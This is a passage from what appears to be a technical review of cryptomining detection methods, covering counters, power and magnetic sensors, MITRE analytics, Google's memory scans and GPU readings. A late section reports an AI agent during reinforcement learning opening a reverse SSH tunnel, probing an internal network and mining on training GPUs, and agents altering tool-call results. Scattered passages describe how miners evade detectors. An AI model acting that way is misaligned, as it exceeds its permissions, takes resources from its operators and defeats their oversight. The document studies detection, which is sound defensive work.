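Here m is the list of counter readings, p is the contribution of the direct route through the code, and each v is the contribution of one pass through a loop. Each x is the number of passes through a loop, so it must be zero or a positive whole number. If no such values of x reproduce the readings in m, something has diverted the program.

Pott and colleagues tested this on a program that only prints a greeting. They altered recordings of its run, for example by removing or replacing a block, and the check caught at least 92% of the altered stretches. On a small cryptographic library, it caught almost nothing when they weighted the stretches by length. The library spends nearly all its time in a few long stretches with so many loops that almost any reading fits some combination of passes through them. In a simulation with all 17 events and 102,619 checks instead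 of 30, the method caught every alteration. But the extra checks alone increased the program's running time from 0.8 seconds to 11.7, and verifying the readings took another 23 minutes.

Mining is also a long cryptographic computation full of loops, so exact counts help less than they seem to. The method also needs the program's code in advance, but RandomX generates new code eight times per hash, so two hashes would give different counts even on a perfect counter.

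Ordinary PCs don't have an exact instruction counter. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, needed one for a debugging tool that replays a program exactly as it ran. They report that no known x86 processor, the type that includes Intel's and AMD's PC chips, counted completed instructions consistently. On modern Intel chips, they found that only the count of completed conditional branches was consistent. A mining detector doesn't need this precision, because it uses averages over millions of instructions, which are steady even when no single count is repeatable.

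It is still unclear how many ordinary programs have similar averages. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 programs, testing on programs absent from the training data, running them on physical machines, and repeating the split between training and test data many times. The mining study by Gangwal and colleagues falls well short of the first two recommendations. A collection like Zhou and colleagues' 962 ordinary programs would be a much harder test.

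Research on detecting cache attacks gives another reason for caution. In these attacks, a program infers another program's secrets from how quickly it can access memory. Like mining, they use the hardware in a characteristic way, so counters should detect them more easily than malware in general. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) reviewed 48 publications on detecting them with counters and found recurring faults in how researchers measured accuracy, speed and overhead, and in what they assumed about the attacker. Many reported successes were therefore weaker than they looked. Miners can also adapt to detectors, so recall measured on standard mining software may fall when they do.

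### Counters inside virtual machines

O'Callahan and colleagues reported that in 2017 most cloud providers did not make any counters available inside virtual machines, so their debugging tool did not work there. DigitalOcean was the exception. Providers were reluctant partly because counts can leak information from one customer's virtual machine to another's. Foreman gave a similar account in 2018. Both accounts are old for the cloud business, and a defender today would have to check what the provider offers on each type of machine.

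Access to the counters may not be enough to make an alarm reliable. Zhou and colleagues ran two standard benchmark programs ten times on a physical computer and ten times in a virtual machine on the same computer. No event gave matching readings in the two settings, and for most events the readings were only weakly correlated. This suggests that a profile recorded on a physical machine could fail in a virtual one.

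For mining, though, correlation is a poor measure. It shows whether two series of readings rise and fall together, but a steady program's readings barely change, apart from noise. Two recordings of the same miner could therefore have identical averages and almost no correlation. A developer would have to compare the averages directly for each brand of virtualization software. O'Callahan and colleagues found, for instance, that an optimization in VMware's product distorted even the one reliable Intel event until they disabled the optimization.

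The provider controls the physical machine, so it can read the counters regardless of what access it gives customers. It is therefore better placed than its customers to run a counter-based detector.

### When almost every machine is clean

If 100 of an organization's 100,000 machines are secretly mining, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of about 9%. A detector with the random forest's error rates from the test of 1,924 programs would raise 78 correct alarms and about 14,500 false ones, a precision of roughly half a percent.

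Before any alarm, the odds that a given machine is mining are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate (95% / 1% = 95), which raises them to 95 to 999. A precision of 90% requires odds of 9 to 1. Recall is already 95%, so nearly all the improvement has to come from the false-positive rate, which would need to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

These figures assume a single verdict per machine. A detector that judges five seconds of readings at a time makes 17,280 verdicts a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% per verdict would produce about 173 false alarms a day on each clean machine. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the length of time it covers.

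The obvious remedy is to require several detections in a row before raising an alarm. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one reading doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next, requiring k detections raises both recall and the false-positive rate to the power k. Two detections give a recall of 0.95², or about 90%, and a false-positive rate of 0.01², or 0.01%, which is almost exactly what the organization needs.

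Suppose that 500 of the 999 false alarms come from machines running a long simulation that the detector misclassifies as mining. The detector will flag these machines on every check. The other 499 false alarms are still random.

| Detections required in a row | Errors independent | 500 false alarms recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 correct, 999 false (9% precision) | 95 correct, 999 false (9%) |
| 2 | 90 correct, 10 false (90%) | 90 correct, 503 false (15%) |
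| 3 | 86 correct, 0.1 false (99.9%) | 86 correct, 500 false (15%) |

In the second case, requiring a third detection only makes the detector miss four more miners. Similarly, if the detector misses a miner because its training data didn't cover that model of processor, it will keep missing that miner however long it waits.

Interrupts, page faults and brief bursts of activity by other programs cause temporary errors, which should behave more like the first case. A program that resembles a miner produces the second case. Repetition can therefore reduce much of the noise that Das and colleagues describe, but it can't distinguish between two programs that use the processor in the same way.

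Recurring false alarms often share a cause, which makes them easier to resolve. If the 500 machines all run the same simulation, the security team can investigate it once and exempt it everywhere. The exemption has to match the exact program file, not just its name, because an intruder could give a miner the same name.

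## What can power and temperature readings show?

Reading performance counters requires software on the monitored machine, and an intruder with full control of that machine can disable the software or feed it false figures. A power meter outside the machine avoids this problem and needs no login. However, it provides only one number, which rises and falls with everything the machine does, whereas counters can measure dozens of different events.

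### Where to measure power

Power readings are clearest when taken at the chip. Sudden changes in a GPU's power draw start there, often in less than a millisecond, and spread through the server's power supply to the rack, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). GPUs have built-in power sensors, but software mostly gets slow, averaged readings from them, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

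A meter can also go on the server's mains cable. The power supply stores a little energy as it converts mains current for the chips, which smooths out fast changes. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes a measurement on a supply that fed a single GPU. The GPU's current jumped from about 5 to nearly 20 amperes within a few milliseconds, an increase of roughly 180 watts. The current from the wall followed tens of milliseconds later. A reading from the mains cable also includes the power used by the fans, memory and disks.

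A rack's power meter measures the total draw of all its servers. Suppose a rack holds 36 servers, and each one's draw fluctuates independently by about 20 watts. The total then fluctuates by 20 × √36, or 120 watts. A miner on one server that adds 35 watts would raise the total by less than a third of that fluctuation. Averaging over an hour would make the miner visible, but only if the other servers' workload stayed the same from one hour to the next. If all 36 servers were mining, the total would rise by 1,260 watts, which would be easy to detect.

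### Why temperature lags behind

Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat. The chip warms up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Its final temperature depends on its thermal resistance θ, the number of degrees it gains per watt. *Analysis and Control of Power-Temperature Dynamics in Heterogeneous Multiprocessors* (2020) estimates θ at 19.48°C per watt for one small device. A desktop processor under a large metal heatsink has a far lower θ, so it can draw 100 watts without overheating.

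The chip and heatsink take time to warm up. In the simplest model, the temperature t seconds after the power rises by P watts is

T(t) = T₀ + θP(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where T₀ is the starting temperature and τ is the time the chip needs to complete about 63% of the change. Take a desktop processor with θ = 0.4°C per watt and τ = 30 seconds (both invented but plausible), and a program that adds 100 watts. The temperature eventually rises by 40 degrees. It has risen by 25 degrees after half a minute and by 39 after two minutes, but a burst of one second raises it by only 1.3 degrees.

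Suppose one program switches between 0 and 100 extra watts every second, while another draws a constant 50. A power meter would show the difference immediately. Both programs eventually raise the temperature by about 20 degrees, and the first makes it fluctuate by only 0.7 degrees, which a sensor that reports whole degrees would hardly register.

The final temperature can also have several explanations. In this example, a room five degrees warmer has the same effect as 12.5 extra watts. Dust raises the thermal resistance, and faster fans lower it. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) models a GPU whose power, and therefore temperature, rises with both utilization and clock frequency, so a busy GPU at a low frequency can be as warm as a less busy one at a high frequency. Temperature is a reasonable way to notice that a machine has been working hard for several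 minutes, but it is of very little use for identifying the work.

### Miners measured by power and heat

*Truth in Web Mining* (2018) compared websites that mine cryptocurrency in their visitors' browsers with websites that show advertisements. The researchers opened each site for three minutes on a desktop with a quad-core Intel processor and took readings every second. The processor and network adapter drew 67.6 watts on the median mining site and 32.4 watts on the median site with advertisements. The processor cores mostly ran at 73 to 77°C with a miner and at 43 to 50°C without one.

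Nine in ten mining sites drew more than 63 watts, and nine in ten advertising sites drew less than 34.2 watts, so an alarm set at 50 watts would have separated nearly all of them.

The study set out to measure what mining costs the visitor, and pages with advertisements are a very easy comparison because the median one used only about a tenth of one processor thread. A video encoder or a demanding game would also push the processor past the 50-watt alarm threshold and heat it up. Website owners can also limit how hard the miner works. If power rises in proportion to the work, a miner at half speed would draw about 50 watts, which is right at the threshold.

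On phones, battery drain is a rough measure of power use. *Dissecting Android Cryptocurrency Miners* (2019) describes a detector that uses it. The paper compares miners with fully working ordinary apps, which makes the test fairer. But battery drain is only one of the detector's many features, so its overall performance is little evidence of how well power readings would work alone.

There is little evidence on detecting miners by heat. *Evolving trends in cryptomining malware* (Mauko, Rubini and Igwe, 2026) reviewed 119 publications from 2018 to 2023, 67 of them on detection. It sorted the features detectors use into code, behaviour while running, network traffic and combinations of these, with no category for power, heat or magnetic fields. Four publications recommended improving detection with side-channel analysis, which infers what a machine is doing from such physical traces. No published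 test seems to have measured how often a detector using only temperature would mistake other demanding programs for miners.

### An infected computer at the wall socket

For *Detection of Potentially Compromised Computer Nodes and Clusters*, Almshari, Tsaramirsis and colleagues (2020) put power sensors on two desktops in a university computer lab and recorded their power draw every second for 48 hours. On the second day they infected one desktop with a virus made with a hobbyist's tool. The virus opened message boxes and random files and slowed the computer down, so its power draw may not resemble a miner's.

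Almshari and colleagues found that an idle computer averaged 41.7 watts without the virus and 60.4 watts with it. With one of the 15 test applications running, the average rose from 43.7 to 61.8 watts. They concluded that power readings can reveal an infection. But in the same tests, a clean computer averaged about 59 watts with either of two other applications running, so a reading of 60 watts could come from an infected idle computer or a clean one in use.

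Oddly, one application's average power fell from 49.2 to 43.3 watts when the virus was active. Something besides the virus probably changed between the recordings.

The virus would have been easiest to notice at night, when the lab was closed and every computer should have been idle. The same is probably true of miners. A power meter can show that a machine is working when nobody should be using it, but not which program is running.

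### One sensor for 36 computers

Supercomputer centres are rarely idle at night, so an operator would have to recognize programs by their pattern of power use. Copos and Peisert tested this on a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in work done between 2015 and 2017 and published as *Catch Me If You Can* (2020). One motive was a 2014 case in which a researcher mined cryptocurrency on a supercomputer funded by the US National Science Foundation.

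Copos and Peisert placed a single sensor in line with the unit that distributes power to the rack's 36 computers, or nodes. The sensor sampled the current 30,720 times a second but recorded averages at 120 Hz, twice per cycle of the American mains supply. The researchers ran 12 benchmark programs that imitate scientific software, 50 times each, with nothing else running on the rack.

They then turned the recordings into features for a classifier:

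1. They cut each recording into windows of two seconds, with 240 readings in each.
2. From each window they calculated figures such as the maximum, percentiles and standard deviation, how closely the current resembled itself a moment earlier, and wavelet coefficients, which describe short-lived fluctuations at different time scales.
3. They joined four consecutive windows, so that the classifier judged eight seconds at a time.
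4. They trained a random forest on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds.

Two programs dropped out, at least one of them because its runs were too short. The scores for the other ten varied enormously.

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE (each) | 100% | 100% |
| LU | 89% | 100% |
| BT | 94% | 97% |
| SP | 94% | 84% |
| MG | 100% | 55% |
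| EP | 51% | 76% |
| IS | 17% | 100% |
| CG | 50% | 3% |

The three programs with perfect scores use more of the rack's resources and draw much more current than the other seven, so their patterns stand out. The classifier found every real case of IS, a sorting program, but also applied the IS label to stretches of most other programs, so five out of six IS labels were wrong. IS finishes very quickly, so it may have supplied few test cases, which alone would lower its precision.

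### Several jobs on one rack

A working rack usually runs several jobs at once. To imitate this without using up expensive computing time, Copos and Peisert took the recorded current of one program and added the recordings of up to ten others, each starting at a random point. They justified this on the grounds that each node runs only one application at a time and the power of separate nodes adds up.

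Summing separate recordings is physically sound, but it misses how real jobs can slow each other down by competing for the network. Adding two recordings of a whole rack also counts the power drawn by its idle nodes twice, unless someone subtracts it first. When the second program starts late, much of the first recording doesn't overlap with the second, which makes the task easier. Copos and Peisert used the random starting points to explain why recall for MG sometimes rose as they added more programs.

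Average accuracy fell as the number of jobs increased. MINIFE remained the easiest to identify, with precision and recall of about 93% alongside ten other programs, while SP became much harder to identify. Precision generally fell more than recall, but precision matters more when looking for a few miners among mostly legitimate jobs.

Copos and Peisert also estimated the best accuracy that any classifier could reach with these mixed recordings, based on how much information about the original program survived the mixing. Their random forest came within 15 to 20% of this limit, so a better classifier could improve on it by at most that much. They expected larger gains from sensors that record faster than 120 Hz.

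### Why a steady program is hard to recognize

The experiment's worst confusion, which has direct implications for mining, was between two programs called EP and CG. EP, short for "embarrassingly parallel", divides its work into pieces that hardly need to communicate, and its current is almost constant. CG solves systems of equations, and its recordings look much like EP's. The classifier often mistook one for the other and recognized only 3% of the CG samples.

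Mining is embarrassingly parallel, since every nonce is a separate attempt, and it is steady. The steadiness helps a defender who uses performance counters, because few other programs are likely to match a miner's rates for several events at once. A power meter combines all this activity into one figure. If that figure stays constant, the defender can recognize mining only by the figure's level, which depends on how many nodes are busy as well as on what they are doing. Ten nodes that each draw 150 watts more than usual add the same 1,500 watts to the reading as fifteen that each draw 100 more.

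This is an inference from EP and CG, because Copos and Peisert did not test a miner. They also left out users who try to avoid detection. A miner could, for example, pause at intervals to imitate the rhythm of a legitimate program.

In a different setting, steady power draw made a program easier to detect. In *Detection of Network Scanning in the Internet of Things*, Ottali, Perazzo and Vecchio measured the power of a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, 4,000 times a second. They compared five ordinary activities, such as video streaming and software updates, with a network scan, in which another computer probes the device for weaknesses. Their classifier recognized 97% of the one-second windows recorded during a scan. Power draw was low and steady during the scan and varied more during the other activities. This difference would be less useful on a supercomputer, where many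 ordinary calculations also draw steady power.

Copos and Peisert suggest using their method as a first filter. An operator would train the classifier on the centre's common programs and investigate any job that matched none of them. This could work well at centres where 10 to 50 applications account for most of the computing. But every program in their test set was also in the training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would report an unfamiliar miner as unknown or mislabel it as a known program such as EP.

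### Magnetic fields as a faster power meter

A current produces a magnetic field, so a magnetic sensor can measure a chip's power draw without touching the wiring. In *Cryptomining Cannot Change Its Spots*, Gangwal and Conti (2020) used an ordinary smartphone's magnetometer to detect mining on the processors of nearby computers, mainly two laptops, with an average precision of over 88% and an average F1 score of 87%. These scores are well below the near-perfect ones of counter-based detection on laptops, but the examiner only needs to get close to the machine.

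The most thorough test on GPUs is MagTracer, by Xiao and colleagues. Its $3 sensor mainly picks up the magnetic field of the cables between the power supply and the GPU, where the supply has not smoothed the current. The sensor takes 38,400 readings a second, fast enough to reveal a repeating pattern that slower meters miss.

The rhythm comes from the way a GPU divides up its work. It can hold only a limited number of threads at once, each computing a hash, and it starts a new batch when it has finished the last. Xiao and colleagues found that each batch produces a peak in the magnetic field. The frequency of the peaks is therefore

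f = H / n

where H is the number of hashes per second and n is the number of threads in a batch. An Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti has 28 groups of processing cores, and each group has room for 800 mining threads, so a batch contains 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, this gives about 1,473 peaks a second. The estimated frequencies for the 14 GPU models in the test ranged from about 500 to 2,600 Hz.

Measuring a repeating pattern requires more than two readings per cycle, so MagTracer needs at least 3,000 readings a second for the GTX 1080 Ti. Copos and Peisert's recordings, taken at 120 readings a second, could not show patterns faster than 60 cycles a second. A miner's power draw can therefore look steady in a rack meter's readings but show a clear pattern when measured at the GPU's power cable.

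Xiao and colleagues compared mining with 80 other tasks, 36 of which used more than 99% of the GPU. On average, MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining samples, and its false-positive rate was at most 0.69% on any GPU model. In a room with more than 30 servers, it detected 97.4% and raised no false alarms. Thirteen of the other tasks trained neural networks, but inference was not among the categories.

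Results were worse under less favourable conditions:

- When Xiao and colleagues trained the classifier on one GPU model and tested it on the other 13, average recall fell to 83.3%, and on the worst model it was only 49%.
- Recall also fell below 50% when a demanding game or graphics program took up most of the GPU's time, because it drowned out the miner's rhythm.
- Running two mining algorithms at once reduced recall to 70.6%. This is a practical disguise, since the intruder still earns money from both.
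- Pausing the miner helped the intruder less. Recall stayed above 81% until the pauses took up about 77% of the time, at the cost of most of the proceeds.

MagTracer classifies each second of readings separately, so its average false-positive rate of 0.31% would produce about 270 false alarms a day on a GPU that was always running non-mining tasks like those tested. The rate could be higher for unfamiliar programs, because the training and test samples appear to come from the same 80 tasks.

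The sensor worked well through a metal case only up to about 24 centimetres away, so a data centre would need roughly one per server. Xiao and colleagues found that tapping the GPU's power cables gave an even clearer signal, but this required cutting the cables.

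## What do endpoint agents and cloud hosts look for besides hardware readings?

Software that records which processes are running and where they connect can identify the program behind a suspicious load, which a power meter can't. Security staff can install this software on each machine as an endpoint agent, and cloud providers can monitor their customers' machines from outside. Both approaches also use some hardware readings, mostly processor load.

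### MITRE's alarm recipes

In October 2025, MITRE replaced the detection notes in its catalogue of attack techniques with "detection strategies" (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2025). A strategy consists of analytics, which are rules for raising an alarm. Each one describes a suspicious combination of events, lists the logs that record them, and names the settings that each organization should adjust.

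MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking Detection Strategy* (2025), which MITRE revised in May 2026, has six analytics. One covers the abuse of cloud messaging services for spam. The other five deal with mining:

| Platform | Heavy use | Unwanted program or machine | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | One process with high CPU use for a long time | Mining tools or disguised scripts on the command line | Connections to mining pools or relays |
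| Linux | Abnormal CPU or memory use | Unauthorized processes, scheduled jobs and scripts | Connections to known pools or relays |
| macOS | High CPU use | Programs that run in the background | Lasting traffic to mining services |
| Cloud virtual machines | CPU use above the normal level | New machines that nobody authorized | Traffic to known pools |
| Containers | CPU or memory use above a limit | Unknown or suspicious images | Traffic to mining relays |

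A container packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it separate from other programs on the same machine. An image is the template for a container.

On Windows, the detection could work like this:

1. Sysmon, a logging tool from Microsoft, records that a program has started and what its command line was.
2. Windows' performance monitor shows that this process has kept the CPU busy for longer than a set time. MITRE gives 15 minutes as an example.
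3. Sysmon records a connection or an address lookup by the same process, and the security software compares the destination with a list of known pools and relays.

All three records need to belong to the same process. Otherwise, a video encoder and a web browser on one computer could together meet conditions that neither meets alone. The macOS analytic mentions high CPU use but lists no log that measures it.

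MITRE ATT&CK's *Multi-Platform Behavioral Detection for Compute Hijacking* (2025), a companion strategy that deals only with stolen computing power, adds more specific clues, including connections to ports associated with mining pools (3333, 4444 and 5555) and containers that use a lot of CPU time soon after they start. It also suggests checking which program launched a suspicious process on Windows, so that defenders can exempt their own automated jobs.

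MITRE's recommendation for macOS, to look for connections with a consistent rhythm, is less convincing. Miners find blocks at random times, so the messages that announce new blocks to them come at irregular intervals, and a strict test for regularity could miss those messages.

### Why the combination is stronger than its parts

Heavy load alone is a poor sign of mining. A connection to a mining pool is much more specific, but lists of pool addresses go out of date, and a curious employee may open a pool's website. The two signs together are strong evidence because their errors have different causes. For example, a legitimate simulation may look like mining on every load check, but it wouldn't normally connect to a pool.

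In the earlier example, 100 of an organization's 100,000 machines are secretly mining. Suppose security software sees heavy load on 95% of the mining machines and 5% of the clean ones, a suspicious program launch on 70% and 2%, and a connection to a known mining pool on 80% and 0.1%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the three signs occur independently within each group.

| Condition for an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
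|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Suspicious launch | 70 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Pool connection | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Load and pool connection | 76 | 5 | 94% |
| Load, and either of the other two | 89 | 105 | 46% |
| All three | 53 | 0.1 | 99.8% |

Requiring a pool connection in addition to the load check removes nearly all the false alarms and makes the detector miss only 19 more miners. Also requiring a suspicious launch improves precision slightly but makes the detector miss almost half of the miners.

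MITRE's Windows analytic describes all three signs together. Its Linux analytic is closer to the fifth row of the table, since it combines abnormal use by an unauthorized process with either a pool connection or a scheduled job or script that keeps the miner running. The Linux analytic would catch some miners whose connections look legitimate, but it would also raise more false alarms.

In practice, these signs will not be fully independent. A developer of cryptocurrency software may run demanding programs and connect to mining pools from the same machine, while a skilled intruder may avoid several signs at once. MITRE ATT&CK gives no error rates for its analytics, so an organization has to measure those rates on its own machines.

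An intruder who knows the rule can evade it by avoiding any one of its required conditions. If an alarm requires 15 uninterrupted minutes of heavy load, a miner can run for 14 minutes, pause for one, and keep 93% of the proceeds. Averaging the load over an hour would detect this pattern.

Hiding the pool is harder to counter. The miner can connect through a relay that isn't on any blocklist, using the same port as ordinary web traffic. MITRE ATT&CK also mentions DNS over HTTPS, which encrypts address lookups so a network monitor can't see which sites the machine looks up.

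Cloud providers can do some of the network monitoring. A draft adaptation of MITRE ATT&CK for Amazon's cloud recommends setting GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, to send an alert when a virtual machine looks up addresses linked to cryptocurrency. This check doesn't depend on processor load, so it also covers GPU mining, but miners can evade it by connecting through a relay.

### The missing GPU signal

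None of the analytics in either strategy uses GPU readings, although intruders do mine on GPUs. For example, MITRE ATT&CK's entry on compute hijacking includes ShadowRay, a campaign in which intruders mined on the GPUs of compromised machines.

A GPU miner may leave the CPU nearly idle, so a rule that requires heavy CPU load could miss it even if its process and connections looked suspicious. An organization could drop the load condition for its GPU servers and rely on the process and its connections. It could also add GPU load to the rule, but this would help little on servers that spend most of their time on legitimate GPU work.

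### Scanning memory from below

An intruder with full control of a machine can hide a miner from its endpoint agent. Skidmap, a miner listed in MITRE ATT&CK, is a rootkit, meaning it alters the core of the operating system. A rootkit can remove a miner from the list of processes that the operating system gives to other programs, including security software.

A cloud provider can avoid this problem by using the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The hypervisor assigns each virtual machine its share of physical memory, so it can read that memory without help from the operating system inside. Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection service uses this method to scan a virtual machine's memory immediately after the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine or using its processor time.

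*Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, an announcement by Google Cloud product manager Timothy Peacock, explains why the service doesn't use an agent. Customers have nothing to install or maintain, their machines lose less performance, and intruders have one fewer program to attack. Mining was an obvious first target because, in a Google report from around the time of the launch, intruders had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for it.

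The service recognizes miners in two main ways:

- Hash matching compares hashes of the running program's memory with those of known mining software. A match is strong evidence, but changing a single byte of a memory page gives that page a different hash, so a modified miner may escape.
- Pattern matching uses rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in data. The rules look for features such as the constants in a proof-of-work algorithm. Renaming or rebuilding the miner doesn't remove these constants, because the network would reject results calculated with different ones.

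Both methods can work on RandomX because the software that generates its random programs stays the same, even though the programs keep changing. An intruder could store the constants in scrambled form, but the miner needs the real values when it calculates.

Google Cloud also uses program names, each process's CPU use, information about the machine code that has run, and the processor's performance counters. Cloud customers often can't read these counters themselves. Google does not specify how much the counters contribute to an alarm. The service identifies the process responsible when it can.

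A separate check in the same service looks for rootkits on Linux, partly by comparing the operating system's list of processes with the queue of processes waiting for processor time. A rootkit can delete a miner from the list, but the miner has to stay in the queue to do any work, so a process that appears only in the queue is suspicious.

A miner can sometimes evade the scans because they run half an hour apart. If it starts at a random moment, runs for ten minutes and then erases itself from memory, it has only a one in three chance of being scanned. A miner that stays in memory for a day is scanned 48 times. An intruder could try to unload the miner just before each scan, but would have to guess the timing, since the scans use no processor time inside the virtual machine.

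Google Cloud customers can test its mining detection service by running a harmless program that simulates mining. This shows whether alarms reach the security team, but is little help in estimating how many real miners the service would miss. Google Cloud's documentation doesn't give a recall or false-positive rate.

### Machines that Google cannot scan

Google Cloud lists several limits on detecting mining:

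- Confidential virtual machines encrypt data as it leaves the processor for main memory, so the hypervisor can't read the contents. This protects customers from a prying provider, but it also protects a miner.
- The service doesn't support virtual machines with Arm processors, a different family from Intel's and AMD's.
- Coverage of Windows is limited because the service focuses on Linux programs.
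- The service depends on Google's own hypervisor, so it can't scan memory in a company's own data centre or in another provider's cloud.

An intruder who has stolen a customer's login may be able to create virtual machines of a type that Google cannot scan. MITRE's cloud analytic would help here because it flags the unauthorized creation of a machine as suspicious in itself.

Google Cloud's description of the service mentions the virtual machine's memory and CPU but not GPU memory or GPU readings. The service could still catch some GPU miners. A GPU can't contact a mining pool or load its own code, so the miner also needs a program on the CPU, which a memory scan might recognize.

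### An AI agent that mined on training servers

One unusual report of GPU mining involves ROME, an AI agent that research teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at any time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The reported mining happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

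Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining and attempts to probe the internal network. The developers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, caused by a badly configured firewall or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The developers then compared the times of the firewall alarms with their system telemetry and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular episodes (attempts at a task) in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the commands that led to the traffic.

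In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. Such a tunnel is an encrypted connection that starts inside the network but lets the outside computer send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The developers also found that GPU capacity meant for training had been used for mining. They report that the task instructions hadn't asked for the tunnel or the mining.

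An alarm that coincides with an episode may be only weak evidence that the agent caused it. Developers often run many episodes at once, and if some agent is always running code, every alarm will coincide with an episode. The evidence is much stronger if the traffic came from the same machine as the episode and the agent's commands explain it. The developers say they found such commands, which is the most convincing part of their account.

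### Gaps in the ROME account

The developers don't report how much the agent mined, in which currency, for how long or on how many GPUs. They also don't explain how its code got from the sandbox (the isolated environment where it was supposed to run) to GPUs intended for training. They rule out the task instructions as the cause, but they don't discuss whether the agent could have followed instructions that someone hid in the files or web pages it read.

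The agent may not have been ROME. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but they describe the incident while explaining how they collected training examples. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude and a larger Alibaba model, generated some of those examples, so one of them may have been responsible.

No outside party appears to have publicly confirmed the incident. The research team and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions from Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and The Block also got no answers. Reuters later reviewed more than 200 documents on agents that use Chinese models and found no evidence that any had independently escaped to the wider internet, according to its report, which AsiaOne republished as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). A tunnel to an outside computer comes close to an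 escape, though Reuters may have used a stricter definition.

### Which detectors could have caught the agent

The developers credit the firewall with the first warning and don't mention GPU readings, although their unspecified "system telemetry" may have included them. A simple load alarm would probably have been useless, because training servers are supposed to be busy and mining also keeps GPUs busy. GPU readings would have been more useful if the developers could have matched each GPU's activity to a permitted job.

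Process records would also have been less helpful than in an office. The agent had permission to write and run programs, so unfamiliar programs must have been starting all the time. A rule against unauthorized processes requires deciding which ones are authorized, and this is difficult when an AI agent keeps writing new programs.

Network traffic revealed the agent's mining partly because mining requires communication with the outside. If the agent had run a neural network for some unauthorized purpose, using model files already on the server, it would have had no mining pool to contact, and the firewall might have recorded nothing unusual.

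Checking the agent's commands could have given an earlier warning of the tunnel. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that records each tool an agent uses, along with the inputs and the reported result. If these records show that the agent broke a rule its provider had promised it would follow, the provider compensates the user. The rules can include a list of permitted recipients for data. A similar list of permitted computers could have exposed the tunnel if the recorded command included the outside address.

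The same records might not have exposed the mining. If the agent ran a script that started a miner, the record could show only that it ran the script, not what the GPU did afterwards. The method also misses many violations that do involve tool use. In tests on three collections of agent tasks, Hua and colleagues detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when they changed the agents' software to record permissions and security-relevant actions in a structured form. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%, which would produce many false alarms in a training run with many thousands of episodes.

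Such records are also useful only if the agent can't alter them. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The firewall in the ROME case was a separate service run by Alibaba Cloud, so its alarms would have been much harder for the agent to alter.

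## Can a GPU's own readings reveal mining?

MITRE's detection strategies don't use GPU readings, although Nvidia's GPUs provide many. The command-line program nvidia-smi reports power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and load. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring tool for server operators, adds hardware counters that show which parts of the chip are active. Nvidia has also built systems for recognizing mining, and they take very different approaches.

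### The basic readings

GPU load, the most familiar reading, is the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was executing, according to Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi. It doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel used. The A100, a server GPU, has 108 multiprocessors, the units that do the calculating. A kernel that kept only one of them busy would still produce a load of 100%.

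Other basic readings have similar limits:

| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory load | Share of time the GPU was reading or writing its memory | How much data it moved |
| Memory used | Memory that programs have reserved | Whether they are using it |
| Power | Draw of the whole board, either the latest value or the average over a second | Which part of the board drew it |
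| Temperature | Heat of the chip, or on some products the margin below its limit | The effect of the room and the cooling |
| Fan speed | The speed at which the fan should be running | Whether anything is blocking the fan |

Unlike a power meter, nvidia-smi can list the processes using each GPU. On supported cards, it can also show each process's share of the load every one to ten seconds. Administrators can turn on an accounting mode that keeps figures for processes after they end, until newer entries overwrite them, which would help detect a miner that runs only briefly. On GPUs that the operator has split into smaller virtual ones, nvidia-smi currently can't report load, but DCGM can report its own activity figures for each part.

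Some settings that nvidia-smi displays can also expose an intruder. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes GHOST, mining malware aimed at servers that run ComfyUI, an AI image generator. GHOST switches each Nvidia GPU to a mode that lets only one process use it, presumably to keep out rival miners and the owner's programs. It also turns on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program needs it. A defender could watch for unexpected changes in either setting. But turning on persistence mode requires administrator rights, and malware with those rights could also falsify the readings that security software on the same machine receives.

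### What the hardware counters add

Nvidia's *Profiling*, the documentation for DCGM's counters, describes much more specific measurements:

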